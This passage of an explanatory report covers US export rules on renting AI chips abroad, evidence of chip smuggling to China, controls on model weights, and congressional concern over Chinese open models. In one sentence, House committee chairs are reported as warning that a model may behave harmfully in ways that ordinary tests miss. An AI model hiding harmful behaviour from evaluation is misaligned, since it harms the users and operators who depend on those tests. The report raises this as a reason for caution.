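All of these decisions came before the chip shortage of 2026, when refusals would have hurt more. American law also sets a high bar for forcing a company to deal with its rivals. *The Inference Bottleneck* cites the Supreme Court's 2004 *Trinko* ruling, which limits when courts can do so. The European Union's Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, but it applies only to designated companies and services.

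### The US rule on renting chips

Governments can deny access on a much larger scale than companies can. The US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, decided in 2009 that selling cloud computing wasn't an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

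The rule controls the chips that go into a data centre and doesn't treat every rental as an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. A separate part of the rule covers chip shipments to five countries where the US sees a high risk of smuggling.

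| | Rented computing | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres that receive controlled chips, in any country | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil |
| Whose use triggers it | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Any buyer without US headquarters |
| Main exemption | Recommendation systems for online shops and social media | US-headquartered companies, subject to monthly reports |

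A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the parent's location counts. A data centre also can't buy chips for a permitted use and later turn them over to Chinese customers without a licence. The US may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

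The limit on rented computing is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP of one H200 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

chips within the limit = 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

Under Nvidia's setup instructions, 760 H200s could hold 23 copies of Kimi K3. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with arithmetic speed similar to the H200's. The same run would take about five months on 760 H200s. The 760-chip limit therefore allows experiments and modest services, but not training a leading model at a competitive speed.

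The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work as one system. A Chinese developer might be able to rent smaller amounts of computing power from many unconnected data centres. That would suit inference, since each copy of a model can run separately, but would be far less useful for pre-training, in which all the chips constantly exchange results.

Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or reduce the service. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive until 21 December, and the public can comment until 19 January. The rule also has at least one large gap, because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026).

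US policy on owned and rented chips is hard to reconcile with the difficulty of recalling chips once they are sold. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Federal Register notice caps shipments of each product at half of what US customers receive and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. Owning and renting both require a licence, but the US could switch off a rented H200 in Malaysia, while it would have little control over one owned by a company in China.

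### Early effects and the scale of smuggling

Suppliers reacted within days of the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver existing orders. Some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, adding to the supply that has begun to push rents down. Banks have put related loans on hold.

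Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That sum would rent 136 megawatts for five years at the $18.5 million per megawatt that Nvidia pays IREN each year. Some of the business may return if data centres get licences.

Smuggling may involve much more capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it went first. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

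The prices are more suspicious, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far more than ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis values this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server held eight chips and drew about 14 kilowatts, together they would use around 0.4 gigawatts, or about a quarter of the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate covers other routes, including re-exports from the United States, and depends on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to its customers.

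Some of the expensive servers could have been legal, since the US can now license H200s for China, but the broad claim is still credible. Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smuggling is taking place, though he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to PBS News and Newsweek.

Enforcement can be slow, as shown by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sold computing power to Chinese customers. US officials began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The criminal investigation was still under way in November 2026. A Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips. Tracking could locate a smuggled chip, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone turn it off.

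### Controls on models

The US once planned to control weights as well. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last days, required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. It did not cover open weights, which anyone abroad could download. The Trump administration never enforced the framework, and the November rule formally removed the category for model weights from US export controls.

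China's government faces the same problem, because its companies publish many of the best open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until China adopts a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

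The exemption reflects the fact that governments can't control a file once it is published. China can still stop Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu from releasing new models, because all three are under its jurisdiction. If it did, foreign users would keep their current models but miss the next ones. After a year or so, developers of closed models would face weaker competition and could charge more.

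Two US House committee chairs worry about this kind of dependence. In a report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China compare Chinese open models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress then had to create a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models, with Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, as their main examples.

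The chairs argue that a model is even harder to remove than a radio on a cell tower. A company can download it, modify it, rename it and put it in another product without saying where it came from. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the chairs' 12 recommendations. They want products to come with a list of the AI models inside them. They also want the government to support American open models and to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

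The comparison with Huawei is right about tracing but misleading about control. Network equipment depends on its maker for repairs and updates, but a downloaded model runs on the user's own chips, so neither Beijing nor the model's Chinese developer can switch it off. The chairs also argue, on security grounds, that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. That is a good reason for caution about using one in a power station, even if it would be easy to replace.

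A procurement ban can influence companies that want federal contracts, but not criminals. No American purchasing rule would have stopped the break-ins that the chairs describe at several large South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Limits on Chinese models could also strengthen the closed developers, because companies such as Anysphere use open models partly as an alternative to suppliers that compete with them, and the best open models for many tasks are Chinese. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) raises the question of whether American businesses have to choose between expensive US models and cheap Chinese ones. Meta's Muse Spark Open is an American alternative, but it is weaker than Kimi K3 at coding. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged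 Congress to preserve access to open models because they lower costs across many industries (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Software companies have an interest in cheap models, and so do their customers.

### Have chip limits stopped strong Chinese models?

US restrictions on advanced chip exports to China, in place since October 2022, have not so far stopped Chinese developers from releasing models such as DeepSeek R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, is also on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. According to the House report, the US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet at hacking.

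This doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because the limits reduced Chinese developers' access to chips without ending it. The developers had smuggled chips and could legally rent others. Parekh cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Developers could also save compute by following others' research and training on American models' answers.

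The limits seem to have had more effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve. Moonshot AI had to turn away subscribers, and DeepSeek doubled its prices during busy hours. American hosts with plenty of chips can sell the same models, so a shortage in China moves revenue abroad without making the models less available.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Training would then depend on smuggled chips, licensed H200s and Chinese-made chips. Large models take months to develop, so those released in early 2027 will mostly reflect computing power their developers already had. The second half of 2027 will be a better test of the rule's effect. If Chinese models then fall much further behind on private benchmarks, the tighter limits will probably be part of the reason. If the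 developers merely stop publishing their weights, Beijing's export rules or the prospect of higher profits could explain it just as well.
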